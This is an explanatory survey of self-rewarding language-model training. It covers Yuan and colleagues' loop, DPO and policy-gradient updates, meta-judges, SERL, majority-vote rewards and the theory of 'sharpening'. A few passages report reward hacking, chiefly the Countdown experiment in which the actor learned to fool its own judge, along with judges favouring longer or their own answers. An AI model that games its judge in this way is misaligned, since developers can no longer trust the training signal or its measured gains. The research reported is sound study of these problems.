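# Using a Model as Its Own Judge in Self-Improvement Training

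## What it means for a model to judge its own training

Self-judging training methods use one language model both to write answers and to provide some or all of the signal that determines which answers training reinforces. Ordinarily that signal comes from outside the model, such as from human raters comparing two answers, a program checking a solution against a reference answer, or a test suite running the model's code. Developers want models to judge their own answers because outside signals are expensive, and because nobody may be able to provide them for sufficiently hard problems. The worry is that a model with a mistaken belief will write the mistake into its answers and then approve of it.

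A model is called the *actor* when it produces answers (papers also say policy, generator or executor) and the *judge* when it assesses them (or evaluator, critic, verifier). The two roles usually share one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and differ only in the prompt. The actor's prompt contains a user's question, while the judge's contains the question, an answer, and a request to grade that answer.

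"Self-improvement" is a broader term than "self-judging", which covers only cases where the actor and the judge are the same model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-improvement" for any automated learning loop, even one that relies on a separate teacher model or an outside verifier.

### One turn of the loop

The standard example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from a team at Meta and New York University. Before the self-training loop began, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A model wrote the grading examples, but the team kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings, so the process started with a small amount of human judgement.

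1. Take a new prompt and sample four different answers from the model.
2. Give each answer back to the same model with a grading prompt. The prompt offers up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and asks for a short justification before the score. Grade each answer three times and average, because the scores vary from one sampling to the next.
3. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. If their scores are equal, throw the pair away.
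4. Train the model on the pairs, then use the updated model to write and grade the answers of the next round.

The first round yielded 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Even here, two other models helped. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts, and the team used Claude 2, another company's model, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop each training run.

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of tides for a ten-year-old, and the model grades its four answers A, B, C and D at 3, 5, 2 and 4. B and C become a *preference pair*, a training example made of one prompt and two answers, one of them marked as better. Here B is marked as better because the model graded it higher, but nobody has checked whether its explanation is correct. Training doesn't use A and D. It also ignores the size of the gap between the grades, so a pair graded 5 and 2 trains the model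 exactly as the same pair graded 4 and 3 would.

### What the update does to the two answers

Yuan and colleagues trained on their pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised for human preferences. Earlier practice first trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs directly, by minimizing this loss:

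$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen reference copy, normally the model before the update. Their ratio $\rho(y)$ is how many times as likely the answer has become. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference, and a smaller $\beta$ lets it move further.

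The loss falls when the winner's probability rises relative to the loser's, compared with where both started. In the tides example, let $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used. Before training, the two ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some steps B is 7.4 times as likely as it was and C is a twentieth as likely. The logarithms are then about 2 and −3, the term inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the loss is about 0.47. The pair's weight in the gradient also falls, from 0.5 to about 0.38, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

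Each gradient step pushes the winner up and the loser down, but the loss depends only on the difference between their logarithms. If the logarithms were −1 for B and −6 for C, the loss would still be 0.47. In that case B has become less likely than before, C has fallen much further, and the freed probability has gone to other answers, possibly ones that the judge never saw.

The other common update is the *policy gradient*, which needs only a number $r$ for each sampled answer, not pairs. It shifts the weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[r]$, where $\eta$ is the step size. That gradient is the average of $r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the samples, so each answer gets a push in proportion to its reward. Common implementations first subtract the group's average reward. The grades above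 average 3.5, so B gets a push of +1.5, D of +0.5, A of −0.5 and C of −1.5. This update therefore uses all four answers and the differences between their grades.

### What counts as a judgement

A model can also produce the signal without writing a score. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) took the probability the model gave to each score from 1 to 10 and calculated the weighted average. For example, a judge that puts 50 percent on 7, 30 percent on 8 and 20 percent on 6 returns 7.1, which carries more information than a 7 alone.

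Many methods instead have the model choose the better of two answers. The model then doesn't have to apply an absolute scale consistently, but models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about sound, turns pairwise verdicts into a reward by comparing each answer with every other candidate in its group, counting 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and averaging the scores. An answer with two wins and a tie against three rivals earns 0.83.

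Self-judging is often combined with an outside check. *AudioRSI* adds its win rate to a reward for getting the final answer right. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains agents to repair software, using tests to decide whether an attempt worked and the model to rank only attempts with the same test result. The same model acts and judges, but as judge it also sees a reference solution that the actor never gets. Because the judge has much better information than the actor, a good result from this set-up is weak evidence that self-judging would work without outside help.

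It also matters whether the judge changes during training. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the judge is always the latest model, so it can get better or worse along with the actor. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) instead uses a frozen snapshot of the initial model as judge throughout, which keeps the judge from drifting but also from improving. The snapshot compares answers on one criterion at a time, and each newly added criterion carries half the weight of the reward.

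Scores and verdicts are *written judgements*, in which the model reads an answer and writes an assessment of it. Two other signals are *internal signals*, which involve no reading. One is majority vote. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each mathematics problem, extracted the final result from each, and treated the most frequent result as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. If 30 of the 64 answers end in "42" and the others are spread across many different results, training reinforces those 30 whether or not 42 is right. The method needs short results that a program can compare, so it suits arithmetic better than essays.

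The other internal signal is confidence. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses "self-certainty" as the only reward. At each step of an answer a language model spreads probability over every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and self-certainty measures how far that spread lies from a perfectly even one, averaged over the length $|y|$ of the answer:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

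$U$ is the uniform distribution, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The reward is high when the model is nearly certain what comes next. Researchers disagree about whether maximizing this reward yields lasting gains. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) starts from this question and proposes using the reward only selectively.

Findings about internal signals such as majority votes do not automatically hold for a model that reads its answers and grades them in writing. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison of votes, confidence and related rewards, explicitly excludes written self-rewarding of the kind Yuan and colleagues practise. It also classes self-verification, where a model checks its own solution, as an "external" reward, on the ground that checking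 can be computationally easier than solving.

Written scores and votes can each be used with either DPO or a policy gradient. Yuan and colleagues use written scores with DPO, and Lee and colleagues use them with a policy gradient. Zuo and colleagues use votes with a policy gradient, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them with DPO.

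### Weights or a table

All the methods so far store what the model learns in its weights. The actor and judge share those weights, so training the model on a question about tides may change how it writes about anything else and how it grades.

Another design leaves the model unchanged and adjusts how often it uses each prompting strategy. *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives an agent 11 strategies, such as working step by step or synthesizing several viewpoints, and a table of weights that set the probability of drawing each one. In each round, the agent answers the task once with a drawn strategy and once with the step-by-step strategy, as a fixed baseline. A judge picks the better answer. If the drawn strategy wins, its weight is multiplied by 1.08; otherwise, it is multiplied by 0.96. All weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. If all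 strategies start at 9.1 percent, one win raises a strategy's weight to about 9.7 percent, and one loss lowers it to about 8.8 percent.

Because a win counts twice as much as a loss, a strategy tends to gain weight even if it wins only slightly more than a third of its comparisons. Some concentration on a few strategies would appear even if the judge picked winners at random. Liu reports this and uses a simulated random judge for comparison.

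Such an agent learns how often to use each strategy. Erasing the table restores the original system, and the judge never changes. This type of experiment can reveal a judge's leanings, and whether leanings picked up on text tasks persist on image tasks, but it cannot show a model becoming better or worse at either role. Confusingly, Liu calls the table procedure "test-time reinforcement learning", the same name Zuo and colleagues gave to their method of retraining the weights.

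### Where the idea came from

This line of work begins with *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They had a model criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers using written principles, then fine-tuned it on the rewrites. A model then chose the less harmful of two answers, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness in the reinforcement learning that followed. This judge was typically a separate pretrained model, so the method was not strictly self-judging. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google compared such AI feedback with human feedback directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the change from human to AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does. Most of Lee and colleagues' experiments used a judge larger than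 the actor, but in one, on helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint the actor started from. Human raters preferred the trained model to that checkpoint 66 percent of the time. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues let the judge change with the actor. Reinforcement learning without labels, based on votes and on confidence, followed in 2025. The blog notes *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) describe the Chinese developer DeepSeek using the actor itself as reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. If the notes are accurate, the practice has reached large commercial models.

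### Where opinions divide

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that when label-free training works "remains unsettled", and the same is true of self-judging in general. Yuan et al. represent the hopeful view that the loop improves both the answers and the judge. He et al. argue that rewards from votes and confidence only move probability towards answers the model already favoured, an effect they call sharpening. Others worry about bias, because if a judge rates its own answers above equally good ones from elsewhere, the loop will reinforce that favouritism. Liu's experiments suggest that an agent which judges itself keeps its preferences stable when it moves between text and images, while a judge from another model family makes them drift. Which of these views holds, and where, depends on whether a model judges better than it answers and whether what it learns carries over to other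 tasks and kinds of input. It also depends on whether the actor learns to exploit its own judge, and how much outside truth, meaning any signal the model does not produce itself, is enough to prevent that.

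## The view that self-judging improves both the answers and the judge

The usual way of training on human preferences uses a separate reward model that stays fixed while the language model keeps changing. Human raters can teach the reward model only about answers they are able to assess. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model more capable than people will need better feedback than people can give, and that a judge that keeps learning is one way to get it.

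Yuan and colleagues expect the model to improve as a judge because grading is also a form of instruction following. Marking an answer out of five requires careful reading, applying criteria and writing a short justification, much like many user requests. Models trained on many tasks at once often improve on all of them because the tasks share weights, and the researchers hope the same will happen with answering and grading. Training that improves instruction following should therefore improve grading too. The next round's preference pairs would then be more accurate, and the cycle would repeat, although the researchers expect the effect to level off in practice.

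On this view, self-judging improves both the model's answers and its judging. These claims need separate evidence, and it is much harder to show that the judging has improved by a standard the model did not set.

### Two self-judged rounds on Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues tested three models, one from before the loop and one from each of two self-judged rounds. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 everyday requests with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 9.9 percent to 15.4 and then 20.4, which put the last model above Claude 2 and an early version of GPT-4. In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, the second model beat the first 55.5 percent of the time and lost 11.7 percent, while the third beat the second 47.7 percent of the time and lost 12.5 percent. The rest were ties.

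The team tested the judge against human rankings held out of training. These came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people ranked several answers to the same prompt. Before training on any grading examples, the model ordered pairs of answers as people did 65.1 percent of the time. The seed examples raised this to 78.7 percent, and the two self-judged rounds raised it to 80.4 and then 81.7 percent. Neither round included new grading examples, so the later rise is what the argument from shared weights predicts, and it was measured against labels the model did not produce.

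The judge's gain from self-judging is also small. Self-judging added 3.0 points, compared with 13.6 from the seed data, and the test set had only 541 graded answers, so part of the gain may be chance. Changing the wording of the grading prompt had a much larger effect. The model trained without grading examples scored 65.1 percent with the additive prompt, which awards a point for each criterion met, and 26.6 percent with a prompt that described five levels of quality and asked it to pick one.

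The main problem with the win rates is that the answers also got longer, from an average of 1,092 characters to 2,552 over the two rounds. Graders, including language models, tend to reward longer answers, and Yuan and colleagues say that this may explain some of the gain. Their own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts showed the same trend as GPT-4's judgments. This is some reassurance, but the sample is small and people can favour long answers too. The self-judged rounds brought no gain on tests with a fixed right answer. Accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57.5 to 53.1 percent on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mostly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

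### Adding a judge of judgements

Several of the same researchers soon identified a weakness in this design. The loop trains only the actor, so any improvement in the judge is a side effect. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue that this is why the gains level off after a few rounds. They gave the model a third role, the *meta-judge*, which assesses the judge's work. Training starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and each round goes as follows.

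1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and grades every answer eleven times.
2. The procedure picks out the answer whose eleven grades vary most, since that is where the judge is least certain.
3. The model reads the judgements of that answer two at a time and decides which one applies the grading criteria more accurately. It makes each comparison in both orders.
4. The wins and losses become Elo ratings, as in chess. The judgements with the highest and lowest ratings form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs together with the usual pairs of answers.

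The team also changed how it picks pairs of answers, to stop the answers growing longer. A parameter $\rho$ sets the width of a top and a bottom band of scores. The *shortest* answer in the top band becomes the winner, and the *longest* in the bottom band becomes the loser. For example, the four explanations of tides from the previous section had grades of 5, 4, 3 and 2. If $\rho = 0.4$, the top band runs from 3.8 to 5 and contains B and D, so D wins if it is shorter, even though B has the higher grade. The bottom band runs from 2 to 3.2 and contains A and C, and the longer of them loses.

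After four rounds of training with the meta-judge, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, statistically corrected for differences in length, rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent. The plain self-rewarding loop with the same length control reached 35.5 percent. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout, so length is not a good explanation for either figure. On Arena-Hard, a set of more demanding questions, the scores were 29.1 with the meta-judge and 27.3 without it. Each had a margin of error of about two points either way, so the scores are too close to show that the meta-judge helped. Some of the total gain also came before the loop began, because fine-tuning on the human-ranked grading examples had already raised the Arena-Hard score from 20.6 to 24.2.

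GPT-4 models did the grading on both benchmarks. For the judge, Wu and colleagues again had human rankings from Open Assistant, and this is how often each version agreed with them:

| | Plain loop with length control | With meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 61.5% | 63.0% |

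With the meta-judge, the judge's agreement with humans peaks in round 2 and then falls back to where it started. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds and the actor alone in the last two. During those last two rounds, the answers kept improving as judged by GPT-4, with the length-controlled win rate rising from 32.7 to 39.4 percent, while the judge's agreement with humans fell.

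Wu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the judge had adapted to the model's own answers and that the human-written ones in the test had become unfamiliar. In another test, each version ranked answers from the original model, and GPT-4 checked its choice of best and worst. Agreement rose from 61.7 percent before the first round to 64.5 percent after the fourth, but the plain loop, which never trained the judge directly, reached 64.4 percent. The meta-judge version did better on 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled beforehand, at 57.4 percent against 53.0, though this test was small and its labels also came from a language model.

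The meta-judge, which was not itself trained for its role, also grew more biased towards high scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63 percent of the time before training and 98 percent of the time after one round. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which leaves little room to tell good answers from very good ones. The paper identifies this drift, and a growing preference for whichever judgement came first, as obstacles to further progress.

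### Two opinions inside one model

A model trained with DPO provides two ways to evaluate its answers. It can write a judgement when asked, and DPO also implies a reward for every answer, $\beta \log \rho(y)$ in the notation of the previous section, which is higher the more training has raised the answer's probability. If the actor and the judge were improving together, the two evaluations should converge. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the plain loop on Mistral-7B and compared them. The written judgement and the implied reward disagreed on about half of all pairs in each of three rounds, which is the rate expected by chance. They disagreed nearly as often on pairs from the previous round, where the implied reward should closely follow the labels that the judge had supplied.

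Zhou and colleagues added a loss term that penalizes disagreement between the two judgments and low confidence in either, and they applied DPO only to pairs on which the judgments agreed. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.8 to 24.9 percent. The plain loop rose from 10.7 to 12.6 percent, then fell back to 10.7. Training with a strong external reward model reached 15.9 percent, so self-judging worked better in this experiment.

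It is less clear how much of this is due to consistency. The new method also compares answers in pairs, averages over four grading prompts and penalizes length, while the plain loop grades answers one by one. Repeating the third round without the consistency term lowered the result only to 22.7, but that run started from a model that already had two rounds of consistency training.

The experiment also helps in interpreting the older results. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the plain loop raised the ordinary win rate from 16.1 to 28.4 percent, a slightly larger gain than Yuan and colleagues had reported for Llama 2. The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5 to 26.7 percent in the first round and then fell to 24.0, while the answers nearly doubled in length. Nearly all of the apparent improvement on this model came from longer answers. This may not be true of Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, but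 an uncorrected win rate isn't enough to rule it out.

The team tested the judge on RewardBench, a public benchmark of answer pairs with established preference labels. In the plain loop, the written judgements were right about 50 percent of the time for Mistral-7B and 60 percent for the Instruct version. A judge that is right half the time does no better than guessing, which would explain why Mistral-7B learned so little from it. Accuracy was higher on pairs where the two opinions agreed, and with consistency training on the Instruct model it rose from round to round. This is a rare case of a judge improving on labels it had no part in making. However, the higher figure covers only the pairs where the opinions agree, and training changes which pairs those are.

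### Mathematics, where the answers can be checked

Most of the evidence so far depends on GPT-4's judgments. Mathematics avoids this because final answers can be checked against a reference, but it is also where the plain loop does worst. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this weakness to the grading of whole solutions. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o agreed with human assessments at a rate of 0.32 when scoring complete solutions and 0.88 when comparing two versions of a single step.

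One method has the model judge each step of its own solutions. At each point in a solution, the model writes six candidates for the next step, compares them with one another, and continues from the one with the most wins. The best and worst candidates become a preference pair for DPO. Three rounds of this training raised Qwen2.5-Math's average accuracy over six benchmarks from 51.3 to 55.7 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.9 to 60.6 percent for the 72-billion-parameter model. The older loop, which grades whole solutions, raised the smaller model's accuracy from 51.9 to 53.1 percent but lowered the larger model's from 57.1 to 55.8 percent.

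A grader's preference for long or fluent answers can't explain those gains, so in that respect they are firmer evidence than the win rates. But they are smaller than the averages suggest. Two of the six benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, are short competition papers on which one more correct answer adds 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. The larger model solved three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems, and those eight problems account for about four fifths of its average gain. On MATH, a much bigger set, its score rose from 75.6 to 76.6. The smaller model's gain on MATH, from 69.5 to 73.3, is more convincing.

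Before the first round, OpenAI's o1 model also split 28,889 existing solutions into steps and wrote the example judgements. A reward model that the team had trained on labels for individual steps chose which steps to compare. This preparation raised the 7B model's score from 36.1 to 51.3 percent, a gain more than three times as large as that from the self-judged rounds.

The judge, meanwhile, did not improve. After the preparation, it was right on 92.8 percent of 500 test comparisons in the smaller model and 95.6 percent in the larger. Three rounds later, the figures were 92.2 and 95.6. Zhang and colleagues see a dip followed by a recovery, which they attribute to the model's growing mathematical skill. But the 0.6-point difference in the smaller model amounts to three comparisons, and the test labels came from the same o1 procedure as the training examples. The simplest reading is that the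 judge remained about as accurate as before, while the actor moved a little closer to its level.

In that case the actor should also improve with a judge that cannot change, and Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, found that it does. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on about 9,000 integrals that the model had generated as variants of harder ones. A frozen copy of the original model marked each solution right or wrong without a reference answer. It saw only the final result, so the actor's reasoning couldn't influence the verdict. The trained model scored 43 percent on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition. The team reports this as an 8 percent improvement on the base model, and notes that GPT-4o scores 42 percent. On a 20-problem exam, that one-point lead over GPT-4o is a fifth of a problem. But people checked the final answers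 by hand, partly to separate better integration from better formatting.

On an easier set of integrals, the same judge passed about 10 percent of wrong answers and failed about 10 percent of right ones, and the actor still learned. In Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given value, training with the model as judge worked as well as training with a program that checks the expression. Both reached roughly 20 percent above the starting point. The model judge matched the program with only one of the four judging prompts the team tried, and with the others the actor eventually found ways to fool the judge.

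Progress on the competition integrals eventually stopped, and Simonds and colleagues suspect that the frozen judge was the reason. They propose updating the judge along with the actor but did not test whether this would lead to further progress.

### Training actor and judge together

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of a judge that learns. It trains the model at both answering and judging in every step and, unlike the earlier loops, uses no seed examples of grading. The model, Qwen3-8B, writes four answers and then compares every pair four times, twice in each order. Each answer's reward is its share of wins. To control length, a comparison counts only if the winner's length is within 20 percent of the loser's, and a shorter winner earns more. To reward the judging, the method uses the wins to rank the four answers, then gives each verdict +1 if it agrees with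 that ranking and −1 if it contradicts it.

Within a few dozen training steps, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 52.4 to 59.9 percent, with slightly shorter answers than before. In the same setting, the plain self-rewarding loop reached 51.3 percent and the version with a meta-judge reached 54.7. Those two methods were at a disadvantage because Ou and colleagues, to treat all methods equally, left out the seed examples that had supplied most of the judge's skill in the original experiment. On summaries and short stories, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's output to the original model's by about 62 to 38. GPT-4 Turbo gave very similar verdicts on the summaries, though two models from one company may well favor the same kinds of answers.

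The team then removed one reward at a time, which gives the best available test of the argument from shared weights:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 52.4% |
| Reward for the judge only | 51.5% |
| Reward for the actor only | 54.5% |
| Both | 59.9% |

Training the judge alone did not improve the answers, but adding judge training to the actor's training raised the score by 5.4 points. So a trained judge seems to help the actor through the rewards it gives, not through the weights they share. This fits an early result from Yuan and colleagues, whose model answered about equally well with or without grading examples in its seed data. The version with them won 30.5 percent of comparisons, and the version without them won 30.9 percent. The three-point gain they measured on human rankings reflects transfer in the other direction, from answering to judging.

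The experiment shows that a more consistent judge trains the model better, but it doesn't show whether the judge also became more accurate. The judge is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own verdicts, so one that always preferred the more cheerful of two answers would earn the full reward. Testing the judge's accuracy requires independent labels, because gains in win rate don't measure it.

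The judge's accuracy may not matter so much in every setting. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on open-ended questions in medicine, science and research, using different judges. The model did nearly as well judging itself as it did with judges of 7, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The paper takes this as proof that a small model can supply its own feedback. A less favourable reading is that if a judge twenty times larger adds almost nothing, a judge improved through training would probably not add much in that setting either.

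The idea has since spread to agents, which take many actions before they learn whether they succeeded. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) has the model write itself short guidance before each action, then uses that guidance in training to compute a reward for the step. On three benchmarks, this improved results by 8 percent over training with the environment's reward alone. The paper describes a loop in which better behaviour leads to better guidance, which in turn improves behaviour. But training still uses the environment's reward, and feedback on every step could help an agent even if the quality of the guidance never changed.

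### A proof, and the reward it assumes

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer what they call the first rigorous guarantee for the repeated loop. They ask why the loop should settle into steady improvement rather than degenerate, given that a model with a poor start gives itself poor rewards. To make the problem tractable, they define the reward as the logarithm of the answer's probability under the current model, $r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. This reward is an internal signal, close to the confidence rewards of the previous section, rather than a written judgement, but the paper presents the result as an explanation of self-rewarding models in general.

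The central quantity is the *policy condition number*,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the answer that the model considers most likely. If the model gives its favourite answer a probability of one half on every prompt, $\kappa$ is 2. For long answers it can be enormous. A model that puts 90 percent on the likeliest token at each of 100 steps gives the whole sequence a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

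The first theorem concerns a single round, and it is discouraging. A round fails on a prompt if the updated model still gives its favourite answer a probability of one half or less. In the worst case, the share of prompts on which this happens is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $|\Pi|$ the number of models that training can choose among. A model that starts out very unsure therefore needs a very large sample, whatever the algorithm. The second result is the hopeful one. Over repeated rounds, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the influence of the starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. Each round makes the model more certain, which makes the next round's signal clearer, so that a poor start matters less and less.

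The guarantee assumes that the ideal result of each update is among the models that training can reach. It also assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the model's most likely answer keeps at least some fixed probability and some fixed lead over the runner-up. These assumptions are common in learning theory. The important restriction is that the "optimal" answer in these theorems is the one to which the model itself assigns the highest probability.

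Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. If an update follows the reward exactly, it raises these probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescales them to add up to 1. With a power of 2, they become 66, 24 and 11 percent after one round, and 87, 11 and 2 percent after two. The condition number falls from 2 to about 1.2, as the theory predicts. If the second answer is correct, the chance of getting it has dropped from 30 percent to 11. A written judgement could reverse this by grading the second answer higher, but the proof does not cover written judgements.

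## The view that self-judging only strengthens what the model already prefers

Fu et al. prove that a model grows more certain of the answer it already considered most likely, whether or not that answer is right. He et al. call this effect sharpening and argue that votes and confidence rewards can produce nothing else. On their account, scores rise at first because a model's most likely answer to a mathematics problem is often correct, but training adds no new knowledge and makes errors more frequent where that answer is wrong.

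The term "sharpening" comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), who were more hopeful about self-improvement. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, they defined sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards answers that the model itself rewards highly. They wanted to explain how self-improvement could work, since self-training cannot create information that the model lacks. They argued that a model can contain knowledge that rarely shows in its answers.

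Suppose a model starts an answer with the word A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent. After A, there are two possible continuations, each with a probability of 50 percent. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90 percent. Greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest word at each step, starts with A and ends with an answer whose overall probability is 30 percent. Sharpening over whole answers would instead favor the most probable answer starting with B, which has an overall probability of 36 percent. Huang and colleagues tested a version of this without any training, by sampling 50 answers and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding.

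### What one update does to a majority answer

He and colleagues start from the usual objective for reinforcement learning on language models:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its size. Exactly one policy maximizes the whole expression:

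$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Under majority vote, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ has only two possible values, $e^{1/\beta}$ for solutions that end in the majority answer and 1 for all others. Let $p$ be the probability that the current model gives the majority answer, which the share of samples with that answer estimates. After an ideal update, it becomes

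$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

The odds of the majority answer, $p/(1-p)$, grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ in every round. The majority answer is the one with the most votes, even if it has less than half of them. If $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.72, and a leading answer that starts at 40 percent rises to 64 percent after one round, 83 percent after two, and 93 percent after three.

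The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If the leading answer is right, accuracy on this problem follows the same numbers and approaches 1. If the leading answer is wrong and the right answer starts five points behind, at 35 percent, that initial gap decides the outcome, and accuracy falls to 21 percent, 10 percent and 4 percent, approaching 0. The update also multiplies the probability of every solution with the same final answer by the same factor, so sound algebra that ends in 42 gains no advantage over a lucky guess that ends in 42.

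The sequence depends on each round using the latest model as its reference. If the starting model were the permanent reference, the optimum would stay at 0.64 however long training went on. In practice, a permanent reference barely limits the optimum, because the penalty is usually tiny or absent. He et al. omit it from their default runs. When they include it, they set $\beta$ to 0.005, which makes the factor $e^{200}$ and the optimum effectively 1.

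### The theorem and its two assumptions

A theorem by He and colleagues extends this to repeated training. On each problem, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 at a geometric rate, so the remaining probability shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. In the limit, the model produces only solutions that end in the initial majority answer, and the relative proportions of those solutions are the same as at the start.

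The paper makes two assumptions, that the same answer wins the vote in every round and that each update makes progress. The main text states the second as $p$ rising at every step, but $p$ could keep rising without ever reaching 0.50, as in the sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475 and so on. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger condition that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal value.

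Real updates move only part of the way, because training takes one gradient step per batch instead of solving the objective. If a step covers a tenth of the distance, the first update in the example moves the leading answer from 0.40 to about 0.42 instead of 0.64. Near the end, each ideal update with $\beta = 1$ would cut the other answers' combined probability to about 37 percent of its previous value, while each partial update would cut it to about 94 percent. Partial updates lead to the same result, but much more slowly.

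To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four MATH problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The leading answers started with 7 to 15 percent of the samples. After 50 steps they had between 98.5 and 99.8 percent, and the winner never changed. Their ordinary training uses eight samples per vote, which makes the votes far less reliable. An answer with a probability of 13 percent turns up about once in eight samples, so another answer will often win.

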